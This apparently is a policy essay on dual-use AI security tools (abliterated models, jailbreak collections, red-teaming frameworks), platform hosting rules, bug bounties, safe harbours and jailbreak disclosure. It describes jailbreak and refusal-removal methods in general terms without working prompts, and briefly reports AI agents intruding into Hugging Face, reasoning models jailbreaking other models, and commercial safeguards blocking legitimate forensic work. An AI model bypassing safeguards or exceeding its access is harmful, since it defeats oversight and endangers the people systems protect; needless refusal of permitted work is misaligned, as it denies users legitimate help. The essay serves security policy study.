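Access control is the weakest part of abliteration.ai's case. Anyone can start on a free tier, and SC Media reports that the company has not yet introduced robust identity checks, though it is working on measures to prevent violence. By default, the company also keeps no record of what customers send. This protects a bank testing a confidential system, but it would make it hard for the company to discover that a customer was preparing an attack.

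Critics do not accept that a good purpose is enough. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert quoted in the same coverage, compares abliterated models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. Some security firms value the models for advanced red teaming, while others prefer to retrain existing models themselves. The service is a convenience for firms that can do this, and it most helps smaller defenders without their own specialists.

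### What vetting did for Cobalt Strike

Computer security has dealt with similar tools for more than twenty years. Garak's documentation compares garak to one of them, Metasploit, which H. D. Moore released in 2003 as a free framework for testing whether known flaws in a system can be exploited. The security company Rapid7 bought it in 2009 and still offers it to anyone, without checking who they are. Criminals use it, as do teachers, students and professional testers, but Rapid7 presents it as a tool for legitimate users.

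By contrast, Fortra, the current owner of Cobalt Strike, sells the program at a substantial price and screens buyers first. Cobalt Strike, which Raphael Mudge created in 2012, lets a red team imitate an intruder who is already inside a company's network. It still became one of the programs most closely associated with ransomware gangs, because criminals obtained unlicensed copies, removed the licence checks and shared the result. Screening buyers can't prevent this if even one copy leaks.

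The vetting of Cobalt Strike's buyers mattered later because it made a criminal's copy unlawful in itself. In spring 2023, Microsoft, Fortra and a health-sector security group won a court order in New York against servers running cracked copies, relying partly on copyright. In June 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency led an international operation that flagged 690 internet addresses to hosting companies, which took down 593 of them within a week. Rapid7 could not easily have done the same for Metasploit, because its licence lets anyone run it.

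Fortra announced in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies of its product that it could observe had fallen by 80 per cent in two years. This is the company's own measurement, and attacks probably fell by much less because some attackers had moved to rival tools. The improvement came mostly from pursuing leaked copies, at considerable expense. The initial checks on buyers were useful mainly because they gave Fortra a legal basis for doing so.

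If Abliteration.ai started vetting customers, it would have more control than Fortra has over Cobalt Strike. Its model runs on its own computers, so customers have no copy to crack or pass on, and the company can close their accounts. But a rejected customer could download a similar model from Hugging Face for free, whereas Cobalt Strike had no free equivalent when it was new.

The table applies the tests with crime as the forbidden purpose.

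| Tool | Design | Use | Marketing and distribution | Fact that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT, garak, promptfoo | Passes | Probably passes | Passes | Proof that most users attack systems unlawfully |
| Research benchmarks | Passes | Passes | Passes | New prompts for a specific crime, with no method of scoring |
| Pliny's collections | Probably passes | Unclear | Probably passes | Private sale of prompts to fraudsters |
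| Heretic | Probably passes | Unclear | Probably passes, with one badly named model | Instructions that encourage crime |
| General refusal-removed model | Probably passes | Unclear | Depends on the publisher | Extra training for attacks, or advertising for them |
| Abliteration.ai | Probably passes | Unclear | Passes on stated audience, weak on access | Continued service to customers known to be criminals |
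| Metasploit | Passes | Passes | Passes | A version packaged for extortion |
| Cobalt Strike | Passes | Passes for licensed copies | Passes | A seller who knowingly supplies cracked copies to gangs |

The "unclear" entries all concern use, and only evidence about the users could resolve them.

### GitHub and the presumption of good intent

GitHub's present rules grew out of a dispute in March 2021, when it removed a researcher's proof-of-concept code for flaws that attackers were already exploiting in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used e-mail server. Many people alleged that GitHub had acted on behalf of Microsoft, its owner, according to TechRadar's *GitHub reveals cunning plan to identify malware and exploits hosted on platform*. GitHub replied that its policies already prohibited proof-of-concept code for flaws under active attack.

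Both could have been true, which was part of the problem. Microsoft, whose product had the flaw, owned GitHub, which was deciding whether to publish the code under a rule that few researchers could have interpreted with confidence. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Updates Policies on Vulnerability Research, Exploits* notes that people could read the old policies as hostile to dual-use projects in general.

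GitHub asked for comments on proposed policy wording in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021) and debated the changes in public for about a month. The final policy, announced in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), explicitly permits dual-use security technologies and research into vulnerabilities, malware and exploits.

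GitHub's current rule prohibits using its platform "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harms", for example by delivering malicious programs or controlling hijacked computers. Technical harms include downtime, data loss and physical damage. The definition excludes content that had a dual-use purpose, stated or not, before the abuse began. Most statutes leave open the date on which to judge a tool, but under GitHub's rule, a testing program that had an honest use when its author posted it does not become malware if strangers later misuse it.

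GitHub also assumes that people who post dual-use projects have good intentions. It may restrict access in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when attackers are using GitHub itself to distribute the code during a live attack. Even then, it usually just requires users to log in to see the content. The Hacker News (2021) reported when the rule was new that removal is a "last resort". GitHub says it will make restrictions temporary and notify the project's owners where possible, and will hear appeals. It also says it does not aim to remove every copy of a tool permanently.

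It recommends, but does not require, that people who write potentially harmful research code describe the danger in a disclaimer and give a contact address for complaints. The address seems more useful, since it produces a record of how the author responds to reports of abuse.

GitHub does not extend the same presumption to npm, a registry from which developers install ready-made JavaScript packages, because it regards npm as a place for installing and running code, not for research. The distinction is sensible because people who install a package expect it to be safe to run, whereas someone reading an exploit on a code site can study it. Promptfoo, which many people install from npm, should have no difficulty there because it contains nothing that attacks its own user.

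GitHub wrote these rules with traditional malware in mind, and they fit AI tools imperfectly. A jailbreak prompt that gets a chatbot to give instructions for a weapon causes no downtime and destroys no data, so the malware rule hardly covers it. It is also unclear whether a jailbreak counts as an "exploit" and so falls under the express protection for research. Still, GitHub's assumption of good intent is a reasonable basis for keeping L1B3RT4S and Heretic on the site.

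GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) suggested extending the same approach to programs that make deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings. It would again separate actively harmful projects from dual-use ones, on the grounds that code always has some educational value and that researchers who study exploits can build better detectors. This argument is weaker for a program made to undress people in photographs. Studying the program might help researchers recognise its images, but that does not undo the harm to the people in them. A software company, by contrast, can repair a flaw and protect everyone who installs the update.

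### Hugging Face between consent and capability

Hugging Face hosts most of the altered models discussed here, so its policy matters more for them than GitHub's. The version that ConductAtlas captured in August 2026 is dated April 2025. It bans sexual material involving minors and anything unlawful, and lets Hugging Face remove content and close accounts. Users can contest a decision by e-mail or through an outside dispute body.

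ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* lists malicious code and content designed to gain unauthorised access to computers among its restricted categories. This rule plausibly covers a model sold as a hacking assistant, but probably not a general model with its refusals removed, because the publisher made that model to answer everything rather than specifically to break into computers.

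Another, potentially much stricter clause requires users, before uploading, to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that their content could produce child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Removing a model's refusals and uploading the result increases that risk, at least for written propaganda. Read literally, the clause would put a large share of the altered models in breach. But ConductAtlas associates the duty with Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone.

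Hugging Face can also act against content outside its listed categories. ConductAtlas observes that this power comes with no stated criteria, procedure or notice. Consent is supposed to guide its use, and Hugging Face explains in *Announcing our new Community Policy* that this covers what users see and how the platform's content represents people's identities. Consent is a good guide for a model that imitates a real person, but it helps little with a text model that will explain how to write malware, because the person using the model has consented and the future victim appears nowhere in it.

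Even where consent clearly applies, enforcement has been uneven. 404 Media found that Hugging Face was hosting about 5,000 models of real people. After another site, Civitai, banned such models under pressure from payment companies, its users organised on Discord to save copies and upload them to Hugging Face.

*Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Hugging Face took down some but not all of the models for making sexual deepfakes after Transformer, a publication about AI, sent it their addresses. In a separate case, a Hugging Face co-founder said the company removed a model that imitated the Chinese president singing because it breached the terms of another piece of software and because Hugging Face prohibits impersonation without consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that similar models of Joe Biden remained online,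 although the same reasons applied to them.

Models with refusals removed have received the lightest treatment. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models in July with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". By November, Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks and left many others in place. This is consistent with judging models by how they are marketed, though one removal is thin evidence of a policy. The removed model's publisher had advertised a harmful use, while most of the rest are advertised only as lacking refusals.

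Hugging Face can easily apply a marketing test, because reviewers can read a model's page without running the model. But publishers can easily evade the test by changing the description. It might be better to require publishers of altered models to state what they trained the model on and what they changed, with a false answer being grounds for removal. This would at least separate a general model without refusals from one trained for attacks.

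Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face creates a conflict of interest similar to GitHub's in 2021. Nvidia publishes open-weight models and garak, and it now owns the platform that decides which altered copies of its own and other companies' models stay online. If Hugging Face published its reasons for removals, outsiders could more easily tell whether the conflict affects its decisions.

### Reddit's closed forum

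In December 2025, Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum with more than 229,000 members who exchanged ways around AI safeguards. WIRED had found a discussion there about making sexual images with Google's Gemini. One user posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and another supplied a fake image, according to Mwende (2025) in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*. Reddit removed the request and the image after WIRED asked about them. A Reddit spokesperson said the site's rules prohibit intimate media made without consent.

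That rule would have justified removing the posts, and perhaps closing the forum if its moderators had tolerated many of them. Reddit instead cited Rule 8. Briefly's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* identifies this, from WIRED's report, as the "don't break the site" rule. The published rule is about interfering with Reddit itself, and posting a prompt that works on Gemini doesn't obviously do that.

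Reddit later clarified Rule 8, saying it wanted to make more explicit what "interfere with normal use" means. The clarification discussed bots, data scraping, deleted posts and accounts created by automated means, but it did not mention jailbreaks, so it does not explain how the rule applies to them. PiunikaWeb reports speculation that jailbreak prompts might disturb Reddit's agreements to supply data to companies such as OpenAI, but gives no evidence for it. Members of the forum complained that they had received no warning.

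The forum was a mixed case under any of the purpose tests, because some members used it to abuse women and others presumably discussed jailbreaks that harmed nobody. Operators of similar forums can't tell from Reddit's explanation whether their forums may stay if they remove intimate images promptly. The closure may have had little effect on the abuse, since WIRED's limited tests produced bikini deepfakes with basic prompts in plain English.

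X changed its terms at about the same time. According to PiunikaWeb, since 15 January 2026 they have explicitly banned jailbreaking and prompt injection intended to override safety controls. It is less clear whether users may still post jailbreaks for other companies' models on X. PiunikaWeb also claims that GitHub was removing jailbreak repositories, but it names none, and such removals would be unexpected under GitHub's published rule.

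### Who gains from open release

GitHub justifies its policy by claiming that publishing dual-use code brings a "net benefit to the security community". The opposing claim is that lack of skill was the main limit on attackers, and that every free tool reduces the skill they need. Recent evidence supports each claim for different kinds of tools.

Testing frameworks and prompts help defenders by revealing weaknesses that can be fixed. FAR.AI's attacks all used published techniques, and none produced a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that a company can defend its model against published attacks if it makes the effort. Attackers can read about the same techniques, but the techniques become much less useful once a provider has responded.

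A model with its refusals removed does not reveal a flaw that anyone can fix. Defenders can use such models to generate test attacks, as abliteration.ai's customers do, but the models remain just as useful to attackers until something better replaces them. Casper and colleagues' finding on modified image generators and child sexual abuse material is still the clearest evidence that this kind of release can do serious harm.

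For text models the evidence of harm is weaker. The number of abliterated models grew from about 600 to more than 6,000, but this counts uploads, not use, and people often upload several versions of the same model. Stokel-Walker reports that George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November 2026 that frontier capability is now available to anyone "with no guardrails". Kurtz and Schwartz know the field well, but they also run companies that sell protection against the danger they describe.

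The operators of the paid chatbot Kriminal mostly resold Grok's answers, although they could have rented computers and run a free altered model. This is limited evidence that at least one criminal business still preferred a commercial model in the summer of 2026. That preference may not last if open-weight models continue to improve.

Skill is also becoming less important for reasons that have little to do with what people publish. Akerman cites a 2026 paper in *Nature Communications* in which reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, jailbroke other AI models in conversation with a 97 per cent overall success rate. A person gave only the first instruction. If attackers can get a model to do this work, taking down a list of prompts will hinder them less than it would have in 2023. Testers would lose the list too, though they can also ask a model for help.

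The case for leaving prompts and testing programs online is therefore fairly strong, and much stronger than the case for leaving every altered model online. Still, hosts would gain less from deleting altered models than one might expect from the numbers, because anyone with Heretic and an ordinary computer can make a replacement from the original weights. When a company releases a new open-weight model, an altered copy can follow within minutes.

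## What security researchers may test and publish

Researchers can easily get most testing tools because hosts leave them online, but using them within the rules is harder. To find out whether an AI system's safeguards hold, a researcher has to try to bypass them, which the main providers forbid, and she will probably use the same automated testers and prompt collections that criminals use. Her results are of little use to others unless she can publish enough for them to check, but publishing a jailbreak may also help attackers.

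Rule-makers can distinguish a security researcher from an attacker by requiring permission before the test, checking who the researcher is, or judging the researcher's conduct afterwards. Some researchers attack an AI model itself, while others use the model to look for flaws in ordinary software, and approval for one kind of work does not cover the other. Providers pay bounties to researchers who attack models and report the flaws they find, and offer verification programmes to those who use models for security work.

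### Permission before the test

Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), anyone can apply, but only applicants the company accepts may attack its classifiers. They sign a non-disclosure agreement and get free access, for this testing only, to a copy of the latest model with its live classifiers. Anthropic also gives them a set of harmful biology questions and pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to them. It sets the amount using its own scoring guide.

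Participants may tell people that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They may not disclose a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it, and they may not reveal the questions, the models or how the classifiers work. They therefore need Anthropic's permission to publish a paper on their findings. Anthropic may share or publish anything they submit.

OpenAI has a similar private programme, also on biology. In April 2026 it offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single prompt that got answers to five biosafety questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. The non-disclosure agreement for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing and doubled the reward. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure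 agreement if accepted.

Both companies also run public bounties, but these exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) opened one for safety problems in March. It includes prompt injections that hijack another person's AI agent at least half the time, and ways of evading account bans. OpenAI may also pay for other flaws if they lead directly to harm and can be fixed with a discrete step. That condition suits software bugs better than weaknesses in a model's training. Anthropic's public bounty covers its code and infrastructure, and the company asks people to report jailbreaks by e-mail instead. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic added a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model, so its formal channels for reporting jailbreaks now cover more than biology.

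Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether a chatbot still refuses to help with fraud when asked in Bengali. None of these programmes fits her project. If she tests OpenAI's models without asking, she also breaks its ban on "unsolicited safety testing". If she tests Claude and finds a serious weakness, Anthropic welcomes her report under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, but the same policy puts adversarial testing of its models out of scope. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows the policy, so it is unclear whether she could rely on that promise. The invitation to report suggests that Anthropic does not intend to punish people like her, but it is not the "prior authorization" its usage policy requires.

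### Proof of identity

A provider that checks who its users are can relax some safeguards for them without approving each test. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers, for work with its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models:

- Defense Access is for incident response, malware analysis and checking reported vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply, including independent researchers and bug bounty hunters.
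- Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users.
- Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Only organisations can apply, for up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company's in-house red team must provide much more, including evidence of its security programme, background checks on staff and confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but high demand has made the longer reviews even slower.

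These requirements are hard for freelancers to meet. A penetration tester who works alone can't get Red Team Access as an individual, even with a client's written consent. If she registers a company, it can qualify if it has a recognised accreditation or was recently credited in its own name with finding a catalogued software flaw. Without either, the company must be at least a year old and employ at least two certified testers. Even then, its approval covers only its own systems and independent bug bounty research until Anthropic separately approves its work for clients. Serving clients without that approval is grounds for removal.

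Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks. Its usage policy still applies in full, including the ban on unauthorised jailbreaking. By default, Anthropic keeps data from everyone in the programme to look for misuse. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak. According to OpenAI, individuals can apply only for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, which is for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red, for advanced security assessments, is open only to businesses, with a few exceptions. Members of either tier may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass their access to customers.

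Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI vets individual applicants using a government ID check, know-your-customer checks and other signals such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI also requires a paid plan and a physical security key, which protects the account from thieves who want its extra access. If an applicant fails verification, support staff can't overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it.

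Someone who passes vetting may gain less than she expects. In OpenAI's own test of advanced cybersecurity tasks, reported by SiliconANGLE, the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of the tasks, Daybreak Blue completed 2 per cent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, the special model for Daybreak Red, completed 95 per cent. Blue may still be useful for the simpler defensive tasks it is meant for, which the test leaves out, but on advanced work a vetted individual stays almost as restricted as everybody else. The gap between Blue and Red is wider with the newest models, because GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users and relaxes them only under Red.

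| Scheme | Who can join | What it permits | Secrecy and data | Outside its scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's jailbreak bounty | Applicants it accepts | Attacks on its classifiers, using set questions on biology | Non-disclosure agreement, even for fixed jailbreaks | The ban on unauthorised bypassing applies |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Applicants it accepts | Attacks on its models, using a set challenge | Non-disclosure agreement | The bans on circumvention and unsolicited testing apply |
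| Anthropic's cyber verification | Individuals in the lowest tier, organisations in all three | Security work with Claude | Anthropic keeps data by default | Access can be narrowed or withdrawn |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Individuals in Blue, businesses in Blue and Red | Authorised security work with OpenAI's models | No automatic exemption from data retention | Standard safeguards and the cyber abuse policy apply |

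### Conduct judged afterwards

A safe harbour does not require a researcher to ask permission first, but it protects her only if her conduct turns out to meet its conditions.

In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if the defendant was doing good-faith security research. Its definition covers people who test solely to find or fix a security flaw, try to avoid harm, and use what they learn primarily to make that kind of system safer. Someone who uses the findings for extortion does not meet this definition, even if he calls himself a researcher.

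The policy gives defendants no right they can enforce in court, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. It matters less to someone who jailbreaks a chatbot through her own paid account, because she has permission to use the service and would be hard to convict of unauthorised access anyway. The company is more likely to close her account, and the Justice Department has no control over that.

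HackerOne (2026) has tried to deal with that problem by contract. Its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, launched in January, is a standard text that companies can adopt. By adopting it, a company agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the framework builds on the Justice Department's policy and HackerOne's earlier safe harbour for software research.

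The exemption from terms of service is the most useful part for jailbreak research, because those are the rules testers usually break. But a company can promise protection only for its own systems, and only if it adopts the text. The AI safe harbour field is blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bounty, which may mean that Anthropic declined the safe harbour or that nobody filled in the field. An older Anthropic disclosure programme, now closed, included HackerOne's earlier version of the text.

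Anthropic has its own safe harbour for software research. The company presumes good faith if a researcher tests solely to find and report flaws, avoids other people's data and goes no further than necessary to prove a flaw exists. It promises not to take legal action against a researcher who meets these conditions, but it decides whether she has met them. The promise does not mention her account, so Anthropic could still ban her.

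Britain may go further than the American policy by creating a defence that researchers could rely on in court. Its Computer Misuse Act has no special defence for security research, but in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at creating one for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within set limits. Whether it would help people who test AI models would depend on how Parliament defined a vulnerability, because getting a chatbot to explain fraud in Bengali does not let anyone break into a computer.

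### The case for a wider safe harbour

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies voluntarily make two commitments to people doing good-faith safety research. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbour would protect them from losing their accounts. The legal promise alone would be little help to a researcher whose project ends when the provider suspends her account.

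In a talk on the proposal *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers feared breaking the terms of service and losing their accounts, and that this had already happened at several companies. Some also worried that testing a company would hurt their chances of getting a job there. He added that selective access programmes let companies choose who does the research, so some groups and problems get little attention.

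Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that AI companies discourage safety research "by implicitly threatening to ban" independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

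This is good evidence that the rules were unfriendly, because anyone can read them. It is weaker evidence of how much research they prevented, because projects that people decide not to start leave no record. Reports of bans come mostly from the people banned, and providers rarely explain suspensions publicly. The clearest cases are still the suspensions by Midjourney and Baidu in the record of the 2024 copyright rulemaking.

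OpenAI has confirmed one error of its own. It e-mailed some individual members of Daybreak Blue to say that it had removed their access while correcting a technical fault in its verification process, and asked them to verify themselves again. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. They kept their ChatGPT accounts but lost their relaxed safeguards. OpenAI did not say how many people this affected.

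In March 2025, Longpre and a larger group published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They argued that AI lagged far behind software security in reporting flaws, and recommended three changes: standard report forms and rules of engagement for researchers, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a legal safe harbour, and a way to pass each report to all the companies it may affect. The third matters especially for jailbreaks because one prompt often works on several companies' models.

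Providers have since adopted parts of the 2024 proposal. OpenAI's public safety bounty accepts reports that would not count as software vulnerabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now pay for some universal jailbreaks year-round. HackerOne has written the kind of text that the proposal called for. But the paid jailbreak programmes are still selective and secret, which were two of the original complaints. Anthropic asks researchers who find a flaw in several AI services to report it to each company separately, so researchers still have to do the coordination themselves.

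### Why providers keep protection narrow

Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasons for restricting access amount to a general case against a blanket safe harbour, though neither company has published one in these programmes' rules. Anthropic blocks penetration testing in Fable 5 because its legitimacy depends on who does the work and with what authority, and the same reason applies to jailbreak research. Nobody can tell from a researcher's prompts that her intentions are good, and an attacker can easily claim to be a researcher.

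OpenAI makes a more modest claim for identity checks. It expects them, together with its other safeguards, to reduce the risk enough that it can offer dangerous capabilities to more defenders, but it does not expect them to prevent all misuse. The claim is sensible because a criminal who has shown a passport is easier to trace.

Some results are also dangerous in themselves. If a tester gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen more lethal, she now has the explanation, whatever her motives, and anyone who reads her notes may have it too. This is a good reason to keep the questions and answers in the biology bounties secret.

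These reasons support strict limits on access better than they support denying researchers protection after they have tested a model. A safe harbour doesn't require a provider to switch off any classifiers. The student testing refusals in Bengali would face the same safeguards as before, and would ask only that the provider not sue or ban her if she reported what she found. An attacker could claim the same protection only if he had reported his jailbreak promptly and used it for nothing else, which would defeat his purpose.

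The remaining objection is the work involved, since providers suspend accounts quickly and often automatically, and someone would have to review each claim of good faith. Providers could reduce that work by letting researchers register a project beforehand, without having to approve its aims, and by promising a human review before any permanent ban. A provider that already checks passports and professional certificates for thousands of security staff could probably do this too.

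### What ten state bills add

New state laws on AI may make providers more cautious. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, from disclose.io, which campaigns for clear rules on reporting flaws, examines ten measures in seven American states as they stood in August 2026. California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut had each passed one. The measures require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and reduce the risk of catastrophes, including some cyberattacks. None of them creates an offence for researchers or gives them a safe harbour.

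The wording differs between states, which affects which security tests are covered. A Michigan bill covers a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", whether or not the system's owner agreed to it. California and several other states instead consider whether a model acted without meaningful human oversight. That excludes a test that a person directs step by step, but could include an automated scan that a company has hired someone to run. Connecticut defines a cyberattack as unauthorised access or access beyond what was authorised, so a test with the owner's consent is not a cyberattack.

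These measures address disasters that cause more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than ordinary research causes. disclose.io argues that the measures could still affect that research. A developer must list cyberattacks as a catastrophic risk and adopt safeguards against them. Those safeguards apply to ordinary requests, where an honest test may look the same as an attack. NIST conceded in draft guidance that such requests "may not be easily distinguished" without more context.

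disclose.io presents this as an inference, and rightly so. Providers were refusing such requests before any of these laws existed. When Hugging Face investigated the intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, the safeguards of commercial models blocked its first attempts at forensic analysis, and its staff switched to an open-weight model on their own computers. The laws did not cause that. They do give a company's lawyers another reason to leave the safeguards as they are.

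disclose.io recommends that other states copy Connecticut's definition and add a sentence stating that nothing in the law requires a developer to restrict good-faith research on systems the user may test. The sentence would change no legal duty, but a developer could point to it when an auditor asked why it allowed such requests. disclose.io also wants providers to write down what makes a researcher "vetted", so that people without an institution behind them can qualify. Anthropic's list of evidence for each tier does much of this, though it shows independent researchers mainly that the upper tiers are closed to them.

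### When disclosure becomes distribution

Any public report of a jailbreak helps attackers a little, if only by revealing that a weakness exists. The report becomes distribution in practice when readers can use the jailbreak without working it out themselves. A paper that describes a kind of weakness and gives its success rate is mostly disclosure, but an appendix of a hundred working prompts is a prompt collection, even if the rest of the paper has another purpose. Audience and timing also matter. Sending a prompt to the affected provider gives it a chance to respond, while posting the same prompt on a public forum makes it available to everyone at once, including attackers.

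In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that passes reports of flaws between researchers and companies, disclosed two jailbreaks that each worked on several major chatbots with almost the same wording. Two researchers, David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle, had reported one each. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes the idea behind each jailbreak in a few sentences and lists the affected services, but includes no prompts.

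CERT notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March, 50 days before it published. Meta got 38 days' notice and X got 17. CERT's usual practice with software is to publish about 45 days after its first report, whether or not a fix exists, so most of the companies got roughly the normal notice.

CERT wrote in its note that various affected vendors had provided statements and altered their services, but the note contains only DeepSeek's statement and records that CERT had received none from the other six. DeepSeek called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. CERT then marked DeepSeek as not affected by the first jailbreak, although the note's main text lists it as affected. Readers can't tell from the note which services were fixed, or how well. CERT rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own but warned that their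 reach across so many services increased the risk.

0DIN buys jailbreaks from researchers, publishes a short summary of each and sells the rest of the information. A typical entry, *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Fictional API Detection" Tactic*, credits the researcher, Mike Takahashi, rates the severity as low and names the two affected models, from Google and OpenAI. Paying customers can also get the full prompts, variants of them and signatures for detecting them. The entry gives a disclosure date of 13 March 2025 and a publication date more than four months later, on 1 August.

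By the standards that courts apply to sellers, 0DIN looks like a defensive business. It trades under its own name, sells detection signatures alongside its jailbreak prompts and offers a scanner for testing one's own models. But the prompts it sells are working jailbreaks, and some customers get them early. Whether that is safe depends on how carefully 0DIN checks its customers, as with a company that rents out a model that doesn't refuse requests. Outside researchers who can't pay are unable to check 0DIN's severity rating.

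Academic authors sometimes withhold prompts too. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism* (2025), by Bisconti and colleagues, reports success rates across 25 models but prints only a harmless example in place of the prompts that worked. Readers can see what was measured and judge the method, but they can't repeat the experiment exactly. Authors could partly solve this by giving the prompts to other researchers on request, though they would then have to vet those researchers themselves.

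Pliny the Liberator, who normally publishes jailbreaks for anyone to copy, reportedly announced in July 2026 that he would hold one back because it was universal. If the claim is true, he chose the secrecy that providers require of participants in their bounties, without a contract or payment. The public cannot check the claim. FAR.AI's tests are not evidence against it, because they used only published techniques. But an announcement without evidence is easy to make and attracts attention. He could settle the matter by demonstrating the jailbreak to an independent tester, who could confirm the result and keep the prompt secret.

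### Flaws that nobody can fully fix

Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the maker privately, wait for a fix and then publish the details. This works because a software flaw is usually in a particular piece of code. Once the maker fixes it, the details are of little use against anyone who has installed the update, and publishing them gives everyone else a reason to install it. A deadline for publication keeps the maker from delaying forever.

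When a provider runs its own model, publishing a narrow jailbreak after a fix is often at least as safe as publishing a software flaw after a patch. The provider can add a classifier against the jailbreak and protect all its users the same day, without waiting for anyone to install an update. Anthropic did roughly this with the technique that Amazon's researchers reported.

Broader weaknesses are different, because nobody can point to the faulty part. The provider can train the model to refuse the reported prompts, but a reworded version may still work, and the original may succeed once in every few hundred attempts. This makes it unclear whether the flaw is fixed, and therefore when the researcher may publish. A fix at one company also doesn't protect other companies' models with the same weakness. Open-weight models may never have a safe publication date, since old copies stay in use and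 no provider can update them.

The new severity scales add to the pressure for secrecy. Under Anthropic's draft, publicity and the lack of an early fix can both raise a jailbreak's rating, so a researcher who publishes a weakness that is hard to fix can raise the rating of her own finding. That is correct as a measure of danger, but using the ratings to guide disclosure would keep the weaknesses that are hardest to fix secret for longest. Customers and governments most need to know about those weaknesses before they rely on a model.

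Anthropic's disclosure rules for software can lead to open-ended secrecy. The company supports researchers' right to publish and asks to coordinate the timing, but it also asks them to say nothing until it has confirmed in writing that they may, and it sets no deadline for that confirmation. The delay normally ends when the company ships a fix if the problem is a software bug, but it might never end for a jailbreak.

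A better rule would set one date for disclosing that a weakness exists and a later one for disclosing how to exploit it. After a fixed period, perhaps CERT's 45 days, a researcher could publish which models she tested, what kind of safeguard failed, how often it failed, and how each company responded. She would share the working prompts only with the providers and an independent body that could repeat the test, until the prompts stopped working or became common knowledge. The biology bounties would need tighter limits, because even the questions can be sensitive.

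Anthropic's ban on disclosing resolved jailbreaks is harder to defend under such a rule. If the fix is reliable, publishing the old prompt does little harm and lets outsiders check the company's work. If the company fears that small changes to the prompt would still work, it has not resolved the jailbreak, and its customers have some right to know that.
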